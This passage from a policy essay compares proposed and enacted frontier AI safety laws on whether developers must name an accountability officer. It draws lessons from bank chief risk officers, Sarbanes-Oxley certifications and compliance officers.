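The audit could still push companies to make someone responsible, because an auditor who asks why a test is missing needs an answer from a person who was supposed to know. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not start until a year later.

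### Europe's voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these obligations. Its safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and a company can satisfy this section by assigning them as follows:

- oversight to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body;
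- ownership to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research;
- support and monitoring to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development;
- assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit.

The executive in charge of support and monitoring is the closest thing to an accountability officer in any of these texts. The Code keeps that person out of the business they monitor, which SB 1047 did not do for its signatory. But the Code doesn't give them a veto over releases, and a company can divide the job among several executives and doesn't have to publish their names.

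Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must show this another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code, and the company pays them. A signatory that never assigned the four responsibilities would mainly lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

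### The federal bill

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. In September the bill, H.R. 9925, was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

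Section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance practices, and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for implementation". SB 1047 used nearly the same phrase, but it would have required developers to designate such personnel. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, an auditor could report that a company had designated nobody, and the company would have to publish the report, with redactions, but might not have broken any rule.

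The bill directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including their governance practices. The Under Secretary could arguably issue a regulation requiring every developer to name an officer, without another vote in Congress.

The bill requires some individuals to sign or certify reports, but they work for the auditors. The lead auditor signs the annual compliance audit. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their protections were adequate. Its lead assessor would certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing material. No officer of the developer has to sign an equivalent statement, even though the developer has the earliest and fullest access to the facts.

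A company that breaks the bill's audit and reporting rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. Individuals could be penalised only under section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone, including a chief executive, who wilfully breaks a suspension order or directs someone else to could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. An executive who skipped an evaluation the company had promised would face no personal penalty under the bill.

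The bill would also stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says this clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. A state might still be able to require a developer to appoint a responsible officer, since an appointment is none of those three things. The bill would be more likely to block a requirement that the officer file a signed report on the company's safety practices, because that looks much more like disclosure.

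### Who pays under each law

The company pays in almost every case. The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the California figures come from the Future of Privacy Forum.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Must the company designate responsible people? | Who is penalised | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
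| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, and a senior officer must sign a yearly statement | Company | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, for violations causing harm or imminent danger |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Company | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 text | Replaced in March 2026 | Yes | Company | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No, only contact points | Company | $1 million, then $3 million |
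| Illinois act | First duties start 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Company | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force, Code voluntary | Only if the company follows the Code | Company | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending at last report | No, but an auditor would assess the matter | Company, or any person who breaks an emergency order | $1 million per violation per day; for emergency orders, $10 million per day, or prison for wilful breaches |

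An executive may still be personally liable under general law, for example for fraud.

### The case for writing the post into law

Few companies have created such a post on their own, and the three states have given the others no clear reason to create one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found that the law aligned with them only partially or vaguely.

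The present laws may even discourage companies from being specific. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework, and California's law is similar. Suppose one company's framework gives a named officer a veto, while a rival's mentions only "appropriate oversight". If both release a model over the objections of their safety staff, the first has probably broken the law and the second may not have. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to adopt the vaguer wording. A legal duty to appoint an officer would remove some of the advantage of being vague, because the second company would need an officer too.

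A large AI developer might decide that a profitable launch was worth a fine. New York's Act defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. But an executive who had to sign a statement like the one in SB 1047 would be risking their own reputation, and could refuse to sign until they had seen the test results. This is probably the best argument for legally requiring a named officer, although it only applies if the officer must also sign. Britain already requires financial firms to set out what each senior manager is responsible for.

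### The case against

California's approach assumes that nobody yet knows which practices work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that legislators who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Under this approach, a named officer is one design among several. Anthropic is the only leading developer that has tried it, and it has published little evidence about how often its officer has changed a decision.

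This is a good reason not to legislate in detail. It is a weaker reason not to require companies to designate someone, because a legislature could repeal such a short requirement as easily as New York did. If companies never have to say who was responsible, regulators will also find it harder to collect the evidence that this approach depends on.

A more serious problem is that a briefly worded duty might achieve very little. New York's December text gave the designated people no budget, no access to test results and no protection from dismissal, and it didn't define "senior". A company could have complied by adding a line to an overworked vice president's job description. After a failure, the company and the public could then have blamed someone who could not have prevented it. SB 1047 guarded against this by having an auditor check whether the people in charge had real power. New York cut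 that audit before it cut the duty.

Legislators could add the missing powers, but then they would have to decide how a company makes its most important decisions. A legal veto for the officer would fit Anthropic's arrangement, where the officer already has one, but would overturn OpenAI's, where the chief executive decides alone. A legal veto could also turn a disagreement about scientific evidence into a lawsuit over whether the company had respected the veto. The EU's drafters avoided these problems by concentrating on who should not hold the monitoring job, which leaves each company free to decide how its executives settle disagreements.

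New York could make a smaller change by also asking each large developer to name the person responsible for compliance and to report whenever that person changes. A company could then no longer replace its officer without any regulator knowing. The state will soon have the names of three contacts at each large developer, and its new office may consider further reporting requirements.

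## What do bank chief risk officers show about independence?

Appointing a chief risk officer (CRO) does not seem to make a bank safer by itself. American banks that gave their risk staff high rank, high pay and an active board committee came through the 2008 financial crisis better than others, though they may already have been more cautious. When regulators later forced large banks without a CRO to appoint one, researchers found no reduction in risk. Another study linked appointing a CRO to more trading in the riskiest kinds of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency.

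Banks are still the best place to look for evidence, because they have employed chief risk officers (CROs) for three decades and publish a lot about their losses. An accountability officer at an AI developer would also face much the same problem as a CRO, who has to tell powerful colleagues that a profitable plan is too dangerous.

### The job and its protections

A large bank can take the same risk in several places without noticing. One desk buys mortgages, another insures other people's mortgages, and a third lends to a fund that owns mortgages. Each desk may be within its own limit, but all three lose money if house prices fall. Before the 2008 crisis, senior managers at some banks did not realise how many of their businesses depended on risky American home loans. A chief risk officer (CRO) is supposed to add up these exposures, make sure the bank sets limits for the whole company, and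 report when someone exceeds them.

The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of Regulation YY, requires American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $100 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer. The officer must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The duties include overseeing risk limits, testing the bank's controls, reporting weaknesses and new risks to the board's risk committee, and resolving the weaknesses in good time.

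The CRO must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The committee must work only on risk oversight, and its chair must be an outside director who has not worked for the company in the previous three years. It must receive the CRO's reports at least once a quarter. With two reporting lines, the chief executive can't quietly drop an unwelcome finding before the directors see it, and the officer still attends the meetings where executives make plans. An officer who reported only to the board might not hear about a risky plan until the bank had committed to it.

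The Federal Reserve also requires the CRO's pay and other incentives to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. A bonus based on trading profits would be hard to defend under that rule. But the section gives the CRO no power to block a transaction and no protection from dismissal. A chief executive could remove a troublesome CRO without violating the section, although the risk committee would notice and the bank's supervisors would probably ask why.

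International guidance fills part of this gap. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), agreed by bank supervisors from the main financial centres, recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the appointment and dismissal of the CRO. A bank that removes its CRO should announce it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The principles also advise against giving the CRO a second executive post. They are not law, but the European Union has put one of these protections into its Capital Requirements Directive, which bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the directors who supervise management.

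These rules have changed little recently. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes the same double reporting line in the United States, and the Basel Committee lists its 2015 principles as current. In Europe, a revision has required member states since January 2026 to extend the protection from removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

Anthropic's arrangement is almost the reverse. Its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can veto Risk Reports, which is more formal power than the Federal Reserve requires a bank to give its CRO. But Anthropic's policy doesn't cover the RSO's reporting line, pay or protection from dismissal.

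### Did powerful risk officers make banks safer?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six measures:

- whether the bank had a CRO or an equivalent;
- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
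- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They combined the six measures into an index and compared it with each bank's tail risk, the danger of a very large loss. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. For a typical bank, this was 4.7%.

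Banks with stronger risk functions before the crisis did better in 2007 and 2008. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10.6% lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, its tail risk was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. That means the average fall on a very bad day would have been about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. The improvement is modest, but it would be worth having if it required only a senior salary and some extra committee meetings.

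A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and hire a powerful CRO, in which case its caution would explain its safety better than the officer would. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that had suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. They seem to have kept doing business aggressively even after it hurt them.

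To deal with this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. A bank's tail risk tended to be lower in the year after its risk function became stronger, so a permanent difference in culture cannot be the whole explanation. But a bank might also become more cautious for another reason, such as a frightening loss, and then cut its risks and promote its CRO at about the same time. Further tests suggested that this could not explain the whole effect. The researchers think both explanations are probably at work and are very hard to separate.

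The index also combines too many features to show which ones helped. But simply having a CRO can't explain much of the difference between banks during the crisis, because by 2008 every bank in the sample had one or someone similar. The banks differed in how senior and well paid that person was and in how active the directors were. Earlier research cited by Ellul and Yerramilli similarly found that mortgage lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults on the mortgages they issued. Pay is a rough measure of influence, but a bank is unlikely to ignore a risk manager it pays that well.

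Reporting lines may also matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined up to 372 American banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive had significantly better share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' money). More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

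This is the most direct evidence for having an officer report to the board, but it comes from one crisis, and a board that asks to hear from its CRO directly may already be unusually worried about risk. The researchers also measured what happened to shareholders, whereas an AI developer's accountability officer is meant to protect people outside the company, whose losses might not appear in its share price.

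### What happened when regulators required the post

A better test would look at banks that did not want a CRO. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, provided one. Under rules that implemented it, every publicly traded bank with at least $50 billion in assets had to appoint a CRO by January 2015, and banks with at least $10 billion needed a risk committee. (The Federal Reserve has since raised the threshold for a CRO to $100 billion.)

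*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to create these posts with banks that already had them. Other parts of the law affected both groups, so any difference in how their risk changed could be due to the new officers and committees. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, but it did not fall more at the banks that had to create the posts.

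At banks forced to appoint a CRO, risk as measured by share price volatility rose relative to the comparison group, by an amount equal to 23% of the typical level. This is weak evidence that CROs increase risk. Only four banks had to appoint one, because the other 19 in the study that were large enough to need one already had one. Risk at those 19 had also risen more during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers excluded 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

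The same team later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the test, using five measures of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that having a CRO or risk committee was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests, higher risk in 14%, and no clear change in 83%. The team concluded that requiring banks to have them had made no difference to risk.

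With so few banks affected, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from CROs. It also provides little evidence about independence. The researchers counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive had "risk" in their title, and could not tell from public documents whether that person really reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have appointed an officer without giving them any power, though they doubt that supervisors would have allowed it. They see their findings as compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured the strength of the whole risk function.

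The banking evidence gives legislators little reason to expect much from a title alone if they require AI developers to name a responsible officer, as New York briefly did.

### How a risk officer can encourage risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to make heavy use of the riskiest kinds: credit derivatives, swaps, and options traded privately instead of on an exchange. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and better understood.

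The researchers propose two reasons. One is that risk managers had changed their idea of the job. They gained influence in the 1980s by helping banks through a series of crises, then lost it in the prosperous 1990s, when few executives worried about catastrophe. To show they were still useful, they began to promise higher profits for each unit of risk, or "risk-adjusted returns". After a run of corporate scandals, new laws in the early 2000s encouraged banks to promote risk managers to senior posts. Many of the new CROs therefore believed that complex derivatives were a sophisticated way to manage risk, and that finding profitable risks was part of their job.

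The other reason is what the researchers call organisational licensing. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the way a good deed can make people feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Similarly, once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, trading managers may have assumed that someone else was watching for danger and become less careful. The officer would then have to catch mistakes that the managers used to catch themselves.

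The first reason has some independent support. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bank CROs, found that they interpreted being a "business partner" differently. Some wanted to be an expert voice in important business decisions, while others tried to build risk management into how the bank measured performance. Either approach could restrain a bank, but both bring the officer closer to the people who earn the bank's money.

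Causation could also run the other way. A bank that planned to expand in complex derivatives might sensibly hire a CRO first to manage them. The hire would then be a response to the risk, even if the risk appeared in the accounts later. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses had stronger risk functions, as did banks that rewarded their chief executives for taking risks.

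The difference between types of derivative is weak evidence against this explanation. If banks had simply been expanding their trading, they might have bought more futures and forwards too. They did not, which fits the idea that CROs particularly liked newer products. But we would see the same pattern if banks had hired CROs specifically to enter the new markets.

It is also unclear how much risk the extra derivatives added. A bank can use a credit derivative to bet that a borrower won't default or to insure itself against a default. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a larger derivatives trading business was associated with slightly lower tail risk, though the difference was too small to matter in practice. A CRO could therefore have increased a bank's use of derivatives without making a disastrous loss more likely. That would help reconcile the two studies, which covered almost the same years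 but measured different things.

Canadian banks are also a puzzle, because many of them appointed CROs before the crisis yet avoided most of the trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether Canadian CROs had a different idea of their job or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better. Either answer would suggest that having a CRO does not have to encourage risk. The study's claim about licensing is plausible but hard to prove with data on derivatives, because nobody recorded how carefully trading managers behaved before and after their bank appointed a CRO.

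### Two people who gave warnings

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank that needed a rescue in 2008. In evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in 2009, he said he had told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. He said the chief executive, James Crosby, had then dismissed him and replaced him with a sales manager who had no experience in risk management. HBOS rejected this account, and a review it had commissioned from KPMG, its own auditor, supported the bank.

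Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS, because his best-known work concerned sales to ordinary customers, while the heaviest losses came from lending to companies. But the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in its 2013 report on the bank's failure, found a broader weakness in the bank's risk function. The group's risk staff had lower status than the divisions they were supposed to challenge. Successive group risk directors had little experience of risk work and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. Even without being threatened, someone in that position can see that a fight with the head of a profitable division might hurt their career later.

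Madelyn Antoncic was the chief risk officer at Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 turned a banking crisis into a global one. She later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, that senior executives had pushed for growth too hard. In 2007 Lehman moved her to a policy job dealing with government regulators, and its chief financial officer later took over as head of risk.

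According to Wishnick's *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy concluded that the firm's leaders had chosen to disregard signs from their own risk systems that it was taking excessive risks. They also raised its overall risk limit several times as it approached insolvency. A company that raises its limits whenever it nears them can truthfully report few breaches while taking more risk. AI developers write their own capability thresholds and can revise them, so an accountability officer may need a say in changes to the rules as well as in decisions under them.

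The EU requires a bank's supervising directors to approve the removal of its head of risk. A similar rule would at least have made both boards think about the person they were losing. It might have achieved little else at Lehman, where the examiner found that the directors tolerated some increases in risk that they knew about and failed to find out about others.

### When the board wants the risk too

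Giving the officer a reporting line to the board helps when executives are hiding something from directors, but much less when the directors want the same thing as the executives. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026) argue that before 2008, shareholders, boards and managers together shifted risk onto lenders and taxpayers, and that policymakers wrongly blamed managers for failing their shareholders.

Wishnick explains why bank shareholders may prefer more risk than the public would. If a gamble pays off, they keep the profit. If it fails badly enough, deposit insurance and emergency support from the central bank absorb part of the loss, and panic can spread to other banks. The temptation grows as a bank gets into trouble. Suppose its shares are nearly worthless and a trade has a one-in-ten chance of saving it. The shareholders have little left to lose, so they may favour the trade even if it would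 probably make the final losses much larger.

The Dodd-Frank Act was supposed to make risk committees protect the financial system, but Wishnick finds that the Federal Reserve mostly gave them procedures to follow instead of a clear public purpose. He read the committee charters of the 16 largest banks under its rules, and ten did not mention safety, soundness or financial stability. Recent failures suggest that such committees can follow their procedures and still fail to protect the financial system. Credit Suisse's risk committee in the United States allowed the bank to lend so recklessly that it lost $5.5 billion on a single family's investment fund, and Silicon Valley Bank's committee tolerated breaches of important internal controls before the bank collapsed in 2023.

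AI developers have a similar conflict. The company would earn the revenue from a risky release, while most of the people harmed in a catastrophe would be outside the company. A developer that was running out of money or falling behind its rivals would have the same reason to gamble as a failing bank. If an accountability officer reported only to directors chosen by investors, those directors might understand the officer's warning and still decide to go ahead.

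The board's written duties could therefore matter as much as the reporting line. The charter of JPMorgan Chase's risk committee includes a duty to seek to preserve the safety and soundness of the group's insured banks. An AI developer could require its directors to put preventing catastrophic harm ahead of revenue when they hear from the officer. Anthropic's RSO already has a second audience in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a public mission but limited power.

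### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers could adopt most of the protections for bank chief risk officers with little change. A developer could have its officer report to both the chief executive and an independent committee, require that committee to approve the officer's dismissal, and announce any removal. None of these steps requires knowing how dangerous a particular model is. Current US regulations, published online in the eCFR, require large foreign banks to have a US chief risk officer who works in the country and reports to both the US risk committee and the global head of risk. A company such as OpenAI, which has made an Irish subsidiary responsible for following Europe's code, could put a named officer there on similar terms.

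The officer's pay would need more thought, because many staff at AI developers own shares or options, and an officer who did could lose a lot of money by delaying an important release. Asking the officer to hold the shares for longer may not solve this, because a long-term shareholder can also gain from risks that fall on other people. Becht and colleagues include deferred share awards among the post-2008 reforms they consider counterproductive. A fixed salary, set by the committee that receives the officer's reports, would be closer to the Federal Reserve's principle.

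The outside supervision of a bank's CRO is harder to copy than the post itself. Supervisors talk to the bank regularly and see confidential documents. If the chief executive overrules the CRO, an examiner may later ask to see the reasons. No AI developer in the United States has a comparable supervisor, and the state laws mostly rely on published documents and reports. An officer at an AI company who loses an argument has fewer people to turn to, so protection from dismissal matters more than it does at a bank.

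Banks also have decades of data on defaults and daily prices for much of what they own. If a CRO points out that a trading desk is $200 million over its limit, the desk will struggle to deny it. An accountability officer might have to argue that a model gives a little too much help to someone making a biological weapon, based on tests that a colleague can dispute. There is also no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. The officer's authority therefore depends more on judgment, and a chief executive who disagrees can more easily call the dispute a difference of opinion. Banks can still trust their data too much, and one explanation for the crisis is that they relied on history and neglected events that had seemed very unlikely.

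The third difference is that capital rules require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. This gives a bank some protection when its CRO makes a mistake or loses an argument. AI developers face no similar requirement before releasing a dangerous model, and money would not reverse a pandemic or recover stolen model weights. A wrong decision by an AI officer could therefore be harder to repair than one by a CRO, which is a reason to give the AI officer the stop authority that bank rules don't give CROs.

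The study of derivatives suggests how such an officer might go wrong even with all these powers. When deciding whether to approve a Risk Report, Anthropic's RSO must partly judge whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. That is reasonable, but it resembles the way bank CROs learned to pursue risk-adjusted returns. An officer who becomes popular by finding ways to release models sooner may gradually come to see this as the job. The company could help prevent this by judging the officer's performance on the missed tests and weak evidence they find, and not on the number of successful launches.

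Licensing would need a different remedy, because it affects everyone except the officer. Product managers could still have to confirm that their own tests are complete before the officer looks at them. The company could also track whether those managers raise fewer concerns after it appoints an officer. A fall might mean that the models had become safer or that the managers had stopped looking for problems.

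## What did Sarbanes-Oxley and the rise of compliance officers change?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the chief executive and finance chief of every listed American company sign for its accounts. Those who knowingly sign a false statement can go to prison. Financial reporting seems to have improved afterwards, at considerable cost, though it is hard to tell how much the signatures contributed. The post of chief compliance officer (CCO) comes from other rules, which are mostly meant to give one person enough access and protection to find and report violations.

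An executive who vouches for a document does a different job from an employee who looks for what it leaves out, and an AI developer could have either without the other. People often treat these two models as one, partly because both spread after the corporate scandals of the early 2000s.

### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Leaders of both companies claimed not to have known about the frauds. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it, that as far as they know it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the checks a company uses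 to catch errors and fraud, such as having a second person approve large payments. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in these controls and about any fraud by management.

An honest chief executive of a company with 50,000 employees could hardly sign the certification without the words "based on the officer's knowledge", because they can't check every invoice. But this qualifier seems to reward ignorance, since an executive who never asks awkward questions can truthfully claim to know of no problem. Congress partly dealt with this by making the signers also certify that they have designed controls to bring them material information from others in the company, and that they have recently evaluated those controls. An executive who arranges not to hear bad news would have trouble signing that part honestly.

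Congress left companies to work out how to collect the information a chief executive needs before certifying the financial reports. Many ask the head of each division to sign for its figures first, and the managers below to sign for theirs. A sales manager who has counted next quarter's orders early must then either admit it or sign a false statement. The forms also record who vouched for which figures, which helps to identify who was responsible when many people contributed to the reports. But managers can get used to signing without much thought, and if the figures turn out to be wrong, the chief executive can point in defence to signed forms that reported no problems.

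Section 906, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, adds the criminal penalties. The same two executives sign a second statement that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. This statement has no knowledge qualifier, but to convict a signer, prosecutors must prove that he or she knew the report fell short. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, rising to $5 million and twenty years if the signer acted wilfully.

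Under Section 304, if a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonus they received in the year after the faulty report came out, along with any profit from selling the company's shares in that year. Congress did not specify that the misconduct had to be theirs, so an honest chief executive could lose a year's bonus over someone else's fraud. That is harsh, but it gives executives a good reason to look for fraud.

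Some of this already applies to AI developers. Google's owner Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed companies, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. The section 302 certification covers the whole report, not only the accounts. If a listed developer writes in its annual report that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, its chief executive and finance chief are certifying that statement too. They would risk penalties only if the statement was false, they knew it was false, and it mattered to investors, and the easiest way to avoid that risk is to write less about testing.

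### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, while its staff overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. In 2003 he became the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The prosecutors' case looked strong. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, several testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud, and one had secretly recorded conversations with him.

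Scrushy's lawyers argued that these subordinates had run the fraud, hidden it from him, and blamed him in the hope of lighter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Nobody disputed that he had signed, but it was hard to prove what he knew when he signed, and much of the evidence for that came from people who had admitted to lying about the accounts for years. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

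The signature requirement had some effect at HealthSouth, despite the acquittal. It made Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, hesitate, but it did not stop the false report. Smith testified that he at first refused to certify the accounts in August 2002, when the requirement was new, and then gave in. He went to the authorities the following March. A finance chief with a protected route to independent directors might have had a better option than signing or resigning.

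Proving that an officer knew a certification was false would often be harder in AI than in financial reporting. An invented revenue figure is clearly false, but competent scientists may disagree about whether a weak test for biological weapons risk is adequate. Prosecutors would have to show that the officer knew the test was weak, and the officer could usually find an expert to defend it. A certificate that a test took place on a certain date would be much easier to disprove.

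### Did the accounts improve?

A few weeks before Congress passed the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear that their recent financial reports were accurate. If investors thought a signature made accounts more trustworthy, share prices should have reacted when executives signed or failed to. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant reaction in either case. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked only at the 42 bank holding companies in the group and found that their shares gained about 0.3% to 0.6%. Perhaps the signature was more informative for banks because outsiders find it hard to value their loans.

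The Act's longer-term effects are harder to isolate. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, lists restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published), reporting quality and earnings management among the areas where the Act brought benefits. American companies issued more restatements until about 2006 and then fewer for most of the next decade. We would expect this pattern if better controls first exposed old errors and then prevented new ones. But the Act also created a regulator for auditors and banned them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the executives' signatures.

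Some managers also changed how they made their results look better. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after 2002 companies did this less through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions can hurt the company even when the accounts record them accurately. Similarly, if an AI developer's officer certifies only that the promised tests took place, a team under pressure could choose easier tests.

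Most of the argument about the Act's cost concerns section 404, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Management assessment of internal controls* and requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also attest to that assessment. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used a rule that let companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares delay compliance, and compared companies just above and just below that threshold. Those just above it reported their earnings more cautiously, which was the aim, but also paid much more for audits. On balance, the requirement reduced the market value of small firms.

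Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley has burdened small companies more than large ones. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* gives figures from an early review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. In a 2009 SEC survey, companies subject to the auditor's check put their average yearly cost of complying with section 404 at $2.3 million, down from $2.9 million before the SEC relaxed its guidance in 2007. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) similarly concludes that large companies pay more in total but that the burden is greater for small ones.

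That is a serious objection to imposing the same rules on a small manufacturer, but a weak one for a frontier AI developer, which may spend billions of dollars on computing and releases at most a few dozen models a year. A delay would cost such a company more than the paperwork, so staff would need to start collecting signatures well before the launch.

The outside auditor's check may soon cover far fewer companies. Ho reports in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* that the SEC wants to keep the requirement only for the largest class of company and to raise the threshold for that class from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, calculates that about 1,600 companies, or 58% of those now subject to the requirement, would become exempt. Companies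 of any size would also be exempt until they had reported to the SEC for 60 months. GE Vernova, an energy company with $144 billion of publicly held shares, would be exempt because it separated from General Electric only recently.

The SEC was still holding meetings about the plan in November 2026. If it goes ahead, executives at a newly listed AI developer could presumably sign for its financial controls for the first five years without an auditor having to check them. The change would not directly affect safety testing, because the controls are financial, but investors would rely more heavily on the executives' signatures.

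### The officer who looks for violations

The role of compliance officer owes a lot to the US sentencing guidelines. Since 1991, these have allowed a convicted company a lower fine if it can show that it had an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime. Sarbanes-Oxley contributed because Congress used it to order a review of the guidelines. The review led to section 8B2.1, which took effect in 2004.

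The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) requires such a programme to have one or more specific senior people with overall responsibility, and one or more specific people, who may be more junior, with day-to-day responsibility. The people who run it day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. Under the guideline, a programme can be good even if it fails to prevent a particular crime. An AI developer would need a similar principle, because otherwise its officer might be held responsible for every test that someone else skipped.

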